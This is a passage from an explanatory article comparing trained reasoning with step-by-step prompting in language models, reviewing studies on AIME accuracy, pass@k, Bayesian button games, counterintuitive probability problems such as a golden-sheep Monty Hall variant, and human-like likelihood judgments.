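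Olmo's developers trained it on written reasoning before releasing it as a base model, so it had already received part of what others call reasoning training. This also limits the claim that the ability was already there, since a base model trained without such data may have much less of it.

### What the trained model still adds

Adding an opening word helps less on hard problems than the MATH-500 results suggest. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting the base model's replies with "Alright", as the trained model always did, achieved about 35% of that gain, raising accuracy to 13.2%.

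They then let the trained model supply tokens throughout the reply. At every position, the software compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If these differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it drew one from the base model. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The replies averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is still about 250 tokens per problem, and each one changes the text that the base model continues from.

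A prompt would have trouble imitating those interventions, because the benefit came from choosing a suitable word at a particular point, and none of the simple rules the researchers tried could do that. In successful replies to problems that the base model had failed all 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements that changed the text involved ordinary words, and only 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

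The two studies disagree about which part of a response produces the gain. Wang and colleagues found that the base and trained models differed most in the first two tokens and assigned similar probabilities after that. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the later choices contributed more than the opening. Problem difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, since harder problems take longer solutions, which give small differences in probability more chances to matter.

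Other researchers argue that training extends what a model can do. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning extends the limits of a model's reasoning if it continues for long enough. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained this way learn new skills by combining old ones. The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. If a model could already perform two operations separately and learns through training to chain them reliably, it has learned something useful even though neither operation is new.

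### Counting success over many attempts

Much of this debate relies on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. Yue and colleagues made it central in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that trained models solve more problems when each model gets one attempt, but base models catch up when both get many. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model find solutions it could already reach.

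Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on their AIME problems:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with 4% of tokens from the trained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

A weak model can look strong when given many attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. This is valuable to someone who can recognise the right answer, such as a programmer with a good set of tests, but someone who asks once and acts on the reply will still be wrong 90% of the time.

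The base model's 10% average on AIME combines problems it often solved with others it rarely or never solved. As a result, it solved only 43% of the problems when given 64 attempts at each. With a 10% chance on every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them.

The chance of a lucky correct answer also grows with the number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model's wrong answers are not random in this way, but a correct final number among hundreds of attempts is still weak evidence of correct reasoning.

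The last column of the table complicates Yue and colleagues' conclusion. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models scored 6.1 points higher than the trained model. Reinforcement learning had made the trained model's attempts more alike. In 16 replies to the same problem, it produced about 3 distinct openings, while the base model produced almost 16. The trained model's own pass@k therefore understates how useful its choices are. Zhang and colleagues do not take this as proof that training created new lines of reasoning, and the mixture's 5.9-point lead over the base model could be due to chance.

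A user who cannot check answers can still take the most common one from several attempts. Averaged over the four years of the competition, the base model's most common answer out of 16 was right 16.7% of the time, although at least one of the 16 was right for 30.0% of the problems. Voting recovered about 72% of the gain from training, but it took 16 replies of about 3,200 tokens each, and the trained model was right more often with a single reply of 6,500 tokens. The same vote raised the trained model's score to 25.8%.

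### Why latent ability does not make a prompt enough

Each of these methods needs something that an ordinary prompt does not provide:

| Help given to the base model | Test | Recovered share | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Venhoff and colleagues) | Three mathematics tests | 76% on average, after reinforcement learning | The trained model, running alongside |
| Replacing 4% of tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | AIME 2022–2025 | 90.5% | The trained model, running alongside |
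| Most common of 16 answers (Zhang and colleagues) | AIME 2022–2025 | 72% | Sixteen replies to every question |
| Two-token opening, Olmo-3-7B (Wang and colleagues) | MATH-500; AIME 2024 | 109%; 49% | A search for the opening, and control over how the reply begins |
| Optimised instruction, Olmo-3-7B (Wang and colleagues) | MATH-500; AIME 2024 | 76%; below zero | Problems with known answers, a second model, and control over how the reply begins |

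Anyone running the trained model can use it directly, so steering and token replacement are useful for studying what training does but offer a buyer no savings.

The two-token opening is more practical. Wang and colleagues chose it without an answer key by trying 20 likely openings and keeping the one whose answers agreed most often. With 16 replies to each of 30 problems per opening, this still takes 9,600 replies for one combination of model and prompt. The chosen opening may also help little or even lower scores. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best ones for Qwen2.5-Math-7B added only 2 to 3 points. The opening "Alright," lowered Qwen3-14B's score on HumanEval's programming problems from 86.3% to 82.6%.

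Wang and colleagues also tested reply openings that were closer to normal instructions. An automatic tool revised the openings using feedback on which answers were right. For Olmo, the tool's final wording was "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which raised MATH-500 accuracy to 67.0% but lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 12.0% to 9.3%. For Qwen3-14B, it produced a 64-token instruction that raised accuracy on both tests, though less than "Alright," did. The researchers ran the tool only once for each model, so another run might have found better wording.

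These studies do not measure how much an ordinary step-by-step request recovers. Zhang and colleagues told every model to "reason step by step", and both of Wang and colleagues' main prompts made a similar request, so the gaps they report are those that remained between the base and trained models after the request. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base and steered models the same prompt, so their 76% is the contribution of steering alone. To measure the request's contribution, someone would also have to run the base model without it.

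Wang and colleagues measured how much worked examples add to an instruction. Adding four examples raised the MATH-500 accuracy of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, from 19.3% to 38.0%. Its reasoning-trained version scored 62.7%, so the examples closed about 43% of the gap. But the same examples lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B's base model from 72.2% to 52.3%.

Most buyers will choose between finished models, which start from a much higher level. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 87.3% on MATH-500 with thinking off and 96.8% with it on. Starting its replies with "Okay" while thinking was off raised the score to 93.5%, about 65% of the gain from turning thinking on, and roughly doubled their length. This model had already been through reasoning training, so the result is weak evidence about models that haven't.

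Prompted and trained reasoning may also differ outside mathematics. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined how well models recall facts. Trained thinking helped consistently in the Gemini and GPT-5 families. Chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4.1 modestly, and with it Gemma 3 models recalled more facts but less reliably. The paper acknowledges that differences in size or training data between these model families could explain the contrast.

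### Signs of reasoning that a prompt might copy

Since trained models so often write "wait" or "let me check", it is tempting to ask an untrained model for more doubt and more checking. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, give reasons to be careful. They collected 15,282 traces, the written reasoning of 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks included images. GPT-4o labelled each trace for nine kinds of behaviour, and the researchers calculated what they call the lift of each one:

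lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Reasoning training made three of the behaviours much more common. The ranges cover the different benchmarks:

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift, text only | Lift, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 points | +20.1 points |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
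| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |

Other behaviours were most closely associated with right answers, such as using the appropriate facts or method for the subject. Another was sounding only as certain as the reasoning justified, which had a lift of 79.6 points on text and 72.2 with images, and was about equally common in both kinds of model. The paper calls this "confidence calibration", but the label is based on the tone of a single trace, not on a comparison of stated probabilities with results.

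That last lift is probably too high. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces, so it could more easily label confidence as justified in a trace that ended correctly. The negative lift for uncertainty is easier to believe, but it need not mean that doubt causes errors, because hard questions produce both. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight traces of the same question from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, expressions of uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy. Self-correction was associated with a 27-point gain in accuracy in the reasoning version and an 8-point gain in the instruction-tuned one.

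How well reasoning models recover from mistakes depends on the task. In MATH-500 traces where GPT-4o found at least one failure, they reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, they recovered less often, and the instruction-tuned models were more accurate overall (58.4% against 54.1%). The instruction-tuned models also took more shortcuts, which tended to work on this test.

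In a small experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues gave these behaviours as instructions to the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Telling the model to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the right method and notice missing information raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 84.8% to 90.6%. Telling it instead to express doubt at every step lowered its accuracy to 80.2%, and on a set of harder mathematics questions from 58.4% to 46.3%. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the cause remains uncertain. But the wording of a prompt can evidently still matter after reasoning training, and asking a model to express doubt is a poor way to imitate that training.

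### When to pay for reasoning

A prompt is probably enough when accuracy is already near its ceiling, as it was for Qwen3-32B in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, or when the task depends more on recognising something than on working it out. Thinking can even hurt performance on simple tasks. When given one example, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking on the letter operations of *SyntaxBench*.

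Paying for trained reasoning makes more sense when a task needs many dependent steps and nobody will check the answer. The best-documented case is competition mathematics, where reasoning-trained models kept a large lead over models prompted to reason step by step. Finding and counting records in long texts may also justify the expense. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* reports gains of up to 85 points from thinking on such tasks, but it did not separately test a step-by-step prompt with thinking off, so the prompt is worth trying first.

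A model labeled "reasoning" does not always perform better than its instruction-tuned counterpart. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that reasoning versions usually did better, but those in the Ministral family did worse on almost every dataset, sometimes by a wide margin, and the researchers could not tell why.

The deciding test uses the buyer's own questions. Lei and colleagues compared settings within one model while keeping the question and the request for a final answer the same, and four of their settings are enough here:

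- thinking on;
- thinking off, with "Think step by step" in the prompt;
- thinking off, with no such request;
- thinking off, with the opening of the final answer already written.

The last two are the baselines, and the second shows how much of the benefit of thinking the prompt recovers. If thinking can't be switched off, the buyer can compare the reasoning model with a cheaper instruction-tuned model given a good prompt. This compares the two products on offer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

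Suppose accuracy is 70% with thinking off, 82% with the prompt and 86% with thinking on. The prompt recovers 12 of the 16 points gained by thinking, or 75%, so the choice depends on the remaining 4 points. If thinking costs 2 cents more per question than the prompt, it prevents one more error per 25 questions, for 50 cents. Thinking is worth the extra money if a wrong answer costs more than that, including the cost of the time someone spends correcting it.

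Measuring a difference of 4 points takes a fairly large test. With 200 questions, thinking might correct 14 of the prompted answers and make 6 correct ones wrong, and the 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 8 points. With 800 questions and the same proportions, it would run from about 2 to 6 points. That narrower interval puts the cost of preventing an error between roughly 32 cents and $1.10, which is precise enough for most decisions.

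## Using step-by-step reasoning on probability problems

Probability problems suit such a comparison because anyone with the right method can calculate the correct answer, often in a few lines, yet the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Written reasoning should help because it gives the model a chance to replace a quick guess with a calculation. Some questions about likelihood, such as the everyday inferences in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), have no calculable answer and need a different kind of test.

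### Bayes' rule and the four buttons

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, built a game around one such calculation. The player has four buttons, A to D, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the 90% button.

Before the first press, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. Suppose the player presses A and sees red. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that A is biased:

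new probability = (old probability × chance of the evidence if A is biased) / overall chance of the evidence

The prior is the probability that A is biased before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterward. The likelihood is the chance of the evidence if A is biased. Here the prior is 0.25 and the likelihood is 0.9, so the chance that A is biased and gives red is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The chance that A is fair and gives red is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The overall chance of red is therefore 0.6, and the posterior is 0.225 / 0.6, or 37.5%. A second red from A raises it to about 52%, by the same calculation with 37.5% as the prior.

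If the third press of A shows green, the probability that A is biased drops to about 18%, lower than before the game began. One green outweighs two reds because a fair button is five times as likely as the biased one to show green, while the biased button is only 1.8 times as likely as a fair one to show red. A player who noticed only that A had shown red twice in three presses would probably still choose it, although each of the untouched buttons is now more likely to be the biased one.

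### Drawing conclusions and choosing evidence

Presses earn no points in this game, so Guiomar and colleagues could measure how well a player gathers evidence separately from how well they use it. In each round, the software hides up to three buttons, which sometimes forces the player to press a button other than the one they most suspect. With these settings, the best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be biased, and to name the most likely button at the end. An ideal player wins 67.8% of games on average, from 41.7% with two presses to 83.4% with fifteen, compared with 25% for guessing.

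Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61%, though individual scores ranged from 37% to 77%. The best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall into two parts:

loss from gathering = ideal player's success − success of an ideal reasoner given this player's presses

loss from concluding = that reasoner's success − this player's actual success

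They ran eight reasoning models at low and at high reasoning effort. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Player | Loss from gathering | Loss from concluding |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models, low effort | about 8 | about 14 |
| Reasoning models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Extra reasoning reduced the loss from drawing conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from gathering evidence by only 3.0. At high effort, the models on average drew better conclusions than people from the evidence they had. But every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case. Some models tried to press hidden buttons or gave unusable replies, but excluding those games did not change the pattern.

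Too little reasoning about the presses does not seem to be the cause. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on pressing rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final choice, yet the final choice improved more. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds at high effort, the button GPT-5 pressed had a 61% chance of being the biased one, compared with 80% for the button it finally named.

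The results come from one game with one set of probabilities, so they may not carry over to other tasks. They suggest giving a model the relevant evidence where possible, because extra reasoning may help it less with choosing which test to run or which record to look up than with interpreting evidence it already has.

The study does not show what a step-by-step prompt would add, because the instructions asked every model for a single letter. Among the non-reasoning models, one group could produce only one token. Another wrote out its reasoning without being asked, in up to 500 tokens, and comes closest to prompted reasoning. This second group included Claude Sonnet 4, run without extended thinking, which lost only 3.0 points from concluding, about half as many as humans lost.

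Overall, though, models that reasoned without being asked to made limited use of extra evidence. Their estimated success rose by about 11 points between games of 2 and 15 presses, compared with 42 for the ideal player, 40 for reasoning models at high effort and 3 for models limited to one token. The groups of models differed both in their training and in how much they could write, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

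A model can reason at length and still not apply Bayes' rule. Guiomar and colleagues reproduce a 15-press game in which button A showed red on 3 of 4 presses, C on 5 of 7, and B and D on 1 of 2 each. A short chain of thought led to the wrong button. A long one led to the right button, A, but by comparing the shares of red (75% for A and 71% for C). Bayes' rule also favours A, at 44% against 29% for C.

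That shortcut fails in other games. If A shows red on its only press and C shows red on 7 presses out of 8, A has the higher share of red, but Bayes' rule gives C a 76% chance of being biased and A only 11%. The long chain of thought also contained an addition error, which happened not to affect the answer. It put the chance of at least five reds in seven presses of a fair button at 27.75% instead of 22.7%.

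### Standard and counterintuitive problems

Textbook problems usually signal which method to use, and models now solve nearly all of them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) compares 50 problems from an Italian university textbook with 20 whose intuitive answer tends to be wrong. A companion paper, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), contains those 20 problems with worked solutions.

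One of the simpler probability problems concerns a basket of 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man can tell the colours apart by touch with 85% accuracy. He takes an apple at random and says it is green. The chance that he is right is about 39%, though many people would say 85%. Red apples are so common that most of the apples he calls green are actually red. If he tested all 60, he would on average call 5.1 of the green ones and 8.1 of the red ones green, so the chance that the apple is green is 5.1 / 13.2.

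Avena and colleagues tested models from eight developers, each in one configuration with reasoning and one without. Each of the 16 configurations answered every problem four times. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard problems and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones, where the best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 0.84. Reasoning made little difference on the standard problems because accuracy was already high. It helped considerably more on the counterintuitive ones, except with Mistral Large 3.

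The 0.59 averages configurations with and without reasoning, so it understates what a reasoning model can do. It also describes models from the first half of 2026. Newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 models, have come out since then, and current scores may well be higher.

The set has only 20 counterintuitive problems, so each one is worth five percentage points, and the answers to some depend on how one reads the wording. In one problem, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. The published probability that both are petunias is 1/2, which is correct if Bob happened to see one particular plant. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the probability is 1/3.

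Other problems are laborious as well as counterintuitive. In one, two players check 100 hidden coins in different orders, and the first to see two heads wins. The published solution sums four separate series for each player. A model could set up this problem correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong, so a low score on such problems does not always reflect a mistaken intuition.

Avena and colleagues describe their comparison as one of chain-of-thought prompting, but the reasoning configurations used built-in thinking at medium effort, so the gain is evidence about trained reasoning. Some pairs may not isolate the effect of trained reasoning either. Qwen 3.5 Flash appears among the configurations without reasoning and Qwen 3.5 Plus among the top performers, which suggests that Alibaba's pair consisted of two different models.

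Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested chain-of-thought prompting itself. They asked seven older models, including GPT-4o, for the probability of claims whose truth is uncertain. Nobody can calculate the right probability for such a claim, but the answers should still obey basic rules. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, and a claim with an added condition should be less likely than the claim alone.

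Adding "Let's think step by step" changed almost nothing:

| Average over seven models | Direct request | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation miss 100% by more than 10 points | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Narrower claim correctly rated less likely | 58.4% | 57.6% |
| Broader claim correctly rated more likely | 71.8% | 72.9% |

This result may show only that two requests conflict, so it is weaker evidence against the prompt than it looks. The step-by-step phrase came after an instruction to give only the score and no other text, and a model that obeyed that instruction wrote no reasoning. Anyone who wants both the working and a score can ask for the working first and the score on the last line.

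### A familiar problem with a different answer

Famous probability puzzles and their solutions have been in print for decades, so a model can sometimes answer one from memory. To test for this, Avena and colleagues compared well-known paradoxes with versions disguised by a different story. The models solved almost all the familiar versions except Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. On the disguised versions, accuracy was on average more than 20% lower, and configurations without reasoning did worst. Stronger models sometimes recognised the original puzzle anyway, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much the models relied on memory.

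Remembering a well-known problem can lead a model to the wrong answer when the new version has a different one. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and sheep (goats in most versions) are behind the other two. The player chooses a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a sheep and lets the player switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three.

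In the version by Avena and colleagues, one of the two sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a fortune for its return, and the player wants this "golden sheep" instead of the car. The host knows which doors hide sheep but cannot tell the sheep apart. After the player chooses a door, the host randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep. The player, who can tell the sheep apart, sees the ordinary one. Should the player switch?

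Each of the three prizes had the same chance of being behind the chosen door. What matters is how likely the host was to reveal the ordinary sheep in each case:

| Behind the chosen door | Prior | Likelihood of seeing the ordinary sheep | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the player chose the golden sheep, the other doors hide the car and the ordinary sheep, so the host has to reveal the ordinary sheep. If the player chose the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it. If the player chose the car, both sheep are behind the other doors, and the host reveals the ordinary one half the time. Multiplying these probabilities (1, 0 and 1/2) by the prior of 1/3 for each choice gives products that add up to 1/2. Dividing each product by that total gives the posterior, so once the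 host has revealed the ordinary sheep, staying wins the golden sheep with probability 2/3.

The classic result confirms this. Once the door with the ordinary sheep is open, the two closed doors hide the car and the golden sheep. The car is behind the other door with probability 2/3, as in the original game, so the golden sheep is behind the chosen door with the same probability. A player who wants the golden sheep should therefore stay.

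Several models nevertheless answered "switch". The memorised argument, adapted to this version, would run as follows:

1. The chosen door had a 1/3 chance of hiding the golden sheep.
2. The other two doors together had a 2/3 chance.
3. The host has opened one of those two, and the golden sheep is not there.
4. The whole 2/3 therefore passes to the other closed door, so the player should switch.

Steps 1 to 3 are true, but step 4, though it sounds plausible, would follow from them only if the host could never have revealed the prize. In the classic game, the host always avoids the car, so the player sees a sheep whatever the first choice was, and the chance for the chosen door stays at 1/3. Here the host could have revealed the golden sheep, and certainly would have if the player had chosen the ordinary sheep, so the fact that it did not appear is evidence in favour of the chosen door.

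This argument leaves out the likelihood column of the table, but a reader who checks only whether the sentences are clear and the fractions correct would find nothing wrong with it. Asking a model to list every possibility, with the chance of the evidence under each, would at least make the omission visible, though none of these studies tested such a prompt.

### When the prompt contains a wrong answer

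Users often include their own guess in a question, and this can lower a model's accuracy. Avena and colleagues added a wrong suggestion after each counterintuitive problem, presented as the user's opinion. They tried three versions:

| What the user suggested | Average relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer typical of human intuition | 11% |
| The same answer with a flawed argument written by the researchers | 7% |
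| A wrong answer and argument that one of the models had produced earlier | 34% |

A relative fall of 34% would take a model from 0.60 to about 0.40. Every configuration lost accuracy, and reasoning did not clearly protect against the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the better performers without suggestions, but arguments from other models misled them badly. Gemini 3 Flash held up best.

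Avena and colleagues suggest that these arguments persuade models because they resemble correct answers in form and plausibility. But for each problem, they used the wrong answer from the model with the highest overall score among those that had failed it. Other models may already have been prone to these mistakes, since strong models had made them. The experiment does not separate the effect of that tendency from the effect of the argument's quality.

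In either case, the result matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. A checker that sees the first model's answer and argument is in much the same position as the models in this experiment and may repeat the error. It is safer to give the second model only the problem and then compare the two answers. If they disagree, someone should look for the step where the two arguments diverge. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since both models may have remembered the same famous solution.

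### Reading and sampling from data

Many practical questions about chance start from a table of results. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, tested how well six models could work with such tables. One of their prompts lists 60 observations of three variables. The first can be A or B, the second C or D, and the third E, F or G:

| First and second variables | E | F | G |
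|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| A, D | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| B, D | 3 | 3 | 8 |

To find the most common combination, the model only has to find the largest number in the table, which is 10, for A, D and E. A conditional question takes more work. To find the likeliest third value when the second is C, the model has to pick out the two rows with C and add them, which gives 11 for E, 15 for F and 5 for G. The answer is F, with a probability of 15/31, or 48%. A model that used the whole table would wrongly answer E, the most common third value overall.

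Pournemat and colleagues made the tables harder by increasing the number of combinations to as many as 54. At that size, GPT-4.1 mini still identified the most common combination 96% of the time and the most likely value under a condition 100% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65% and 60%. A model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% and 83%, which suggests that reasoning training helps, although the two models may differ in other ways.

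Estimating conditional probabilities was harder than naming the most likely value. In the largest tables, Qwen2.5-7B assigned 17.7% of the probability to the wrong outcomes, compared with 10.0% for the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and 1.6% for GPT-4.1 mini. When the task was only to turn each count into a probability, with no condition, no model assigned more than about 2% to the wrong outcomes. One worked example in the prompt substantially improved performance on the harder tasks. The study did not compare a step-by-step prompt with direct answers.

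Even the strongest models did much worse when they had to count for themselves. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B received the raw list of observations instead of a table, with up to 270 entries for the largest problems. Accuracy fell steeply as the list grew. When GPT-4.1 mini could write and run Python code to do the counting, it performed nearly as well as it had with the table.

The models also had to generate new observations in the same proportions as the table. On the unconditional version, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B matched the target proportions more closely than Python's random number generator did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random samples vary. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands on exactly 50 heads only about 8% of the time, so a source that came close to 50 every time would not be random.

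Statistical tests confirmed that each model's samples depended on one another. A model's earlier entries are part of its input, so it can adjust the next one to keep the proportions right. When GPT-4.1 mini had to produce only one observation per prompt, it strongly favoured common outcomes and seldom produced rare ones. All six models did badly at generating conditional samples. An insurer that used model-generated claims to estimate the risk of a bad year could therefore get too few rare events, too little variation, or both.

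### Which steps to hand to code

These results suggest fairly clearly that software should do the counting, the arithmetic in Bayes' rule, any long sum over cases, and all random draws. Sprague and colleagues found much the same on word problems, where running a program usually gave better results than working through the problem in text. For a single calculation, such as the one in the apples problem, a pocket calculator is enough.

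The model can still do the step that needs language, turning a description into a list of possibilities, a prior for each and the chance of the evidence under each. A program can then finish the calculation or simulate the situation many times. In 3,000 simulated games of the golden sheep problem, the player would first choose each prize about 1,000 times. The host would reveal the ordinary sheep every time the player had chosen the golden one, never when the player had chosen the ordinary one, and about 500 times when the player had chosen the car. Staying would win the golden sheep in about 1,000 of the 1,500 games that match what the player saw.

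Code does not correct a wrong description of the problem. Suppose the model overlooked the statement that the host cannot tell the sheep apart, and wrote a program in which the host avoids revealing the golden sheep whenever possible. The likelihood in the car row would then be 1 instead of 1/2, and the program would report, without an error message, that staying and switching are equally good. The person checking the work should therefore spend most of their time on the assumptions, especially how the evidence came about and what else could have happened.

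A program can also compare options for what to investigate next, provided someone can put numbers on them. In the four-button game, the best strategy requires only the posterior for each button, and Guiomar and colleagues' program calculated the ideal player's results for every length of game in a few seconds on a single processor core. A model that calls such a program after each press does not have to choose the next button itself, the part of the game that extra reasoning improved least.

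## Asking for likelihood judgments and patterns learned from examples

People make many judgments without a formula. Someone who hears of an accident on the highway can say that heavy traffic is likely, but no calculation gives the exact probability. People also learn to recognise patterns from examples without being able to state the rule. In both cases, written reasoning is riskier than on problems with a calculable answer, because the reasons that are easiest to put into words may not be the ones that predict the outcome.

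### Everyday likelihoods

To study such judgments, Kamath and colleagues built a dataset called ProbCOPA from an older test of common sense. Each question in that test describes a situation, such as a drought, and asks which of two effects is more likely: the crops perished, or the water became contaminated. The researchers split 105 of these questions into 210 inferences, and 25 to 30 people rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 100.

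People disagreed most about the inferences with middling ratings, and they never closely agreed that an inference was moderately likely. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because when 30 new people rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones.

Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated every inference 30 times. They largely agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they seldom gave ratings near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 avoided the middle less than the others did. The models' ratings almost always varied less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on all 210 inferences. Making the models choose tokens more randomly did not fix this, because they often produced endless gibberish before their ratings varied as much as people's.

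The comparison of variation is a little unfair to the models, because thirty people have different experiences, while thirty runs of a model use the same weights. One person who answered the same question thirty times might not vary much either. The lack of middle ratings is harder to dismiss, because it also appears in each model's median rating.

Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the chains of thought. In 90 of them, the model explained why the effect was plausible, considered what else might have happened, and settled on a number. For a flat bicycle tyre, one model called pumping it up the most common response, but noted that the owner might replace the tube, take the bike to a shop or do nothing. Most models also wrote more about inferences that people disagreed on. The chains of thought therefore contained signs of uncertainty that the final ratings often did not reflect.

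Human ratings are not the true probabilities, however. If 95% of people with a flat tyre pump it up, a model that answers 95 is right even if most people answer 70. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) checked human and GPT-5 judgments against the rules of probability. It found violations in 58.5% of the human judgments and 18.8% of GPT-5's, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Jhang also runs experiments with ProbCOPA questions, but treats the human ratings only as a description of what people think.

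The study also cannot show that reasoning caused the difference, because its main analysis included no models without reasoning. Two smaller tests give some reason to doubt that it did. Switching from low to high reasoning effort did not significantly change any model's median rating on any of the 30 inferences tested. Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same rating in all 30 runs even though it usually produced no visible reasoning. Kamath and colleagues left that model out of the main analysis because they could not tell what it was doing.

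### Predicting disagreement

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers, prompted reasoning and trained reasoning on a related task: predicting what share of people would call a post hateful, see a given kind of emotion in it, or prefer one of two chatbot replies. The researchers paired DeepSeek's reasoning models with instruction-tuned models built from the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

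They looked separately at cases where people were closely divided, with the minority making up between a third and a half. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, in percentage points, over all five datasets and model sizes:

| | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, direct answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Instruction-tuned model, chain-of-thought prompt | 21.1 | 23.8 |
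| Reasoning model | 24.6 | 26.4 |

The prompted models made the best predictions in both columns. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a prompt did better than reasoning training. Compared with direct answers, the reasoning models did slightly better without worked examples and worse with them. On a random sample of cases, where people mostly agreed, neither kind of model was consistently better.

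Because prompted reasoning helped, Ni and colleagues suspect that the problem comes more from reinforcement learning, which mostly uses tasks with one right answer, than from reasoning itself. They read cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed. R1's responses usually treated the labelling guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's took people's different backgrounds into account.

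Prompted reasoning also creates problems when the task is to score something. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four older models judge the quality of texts from 1 to 9, and recorded the probability each model gave to every score rather than only the most likely score. Asking for a short explanation first made these probabilities more concentrated. On one benchmark, when GPT-4o scored texts one at a time, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale converted to 0 to 1.

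This concentration often lost useful information. Using average scores, Llama 3.1 8B identified the better of two texts 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. GPT-4o hardly changed (88.0% and 87.4%). Small models usually did better with an explanation when they named the better text instead of scoring each one. The researchers measured the spread after only one explanation per judgment, so averaging scores from several explanations might restore some of the variation.

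### Patterns that are hard to describe

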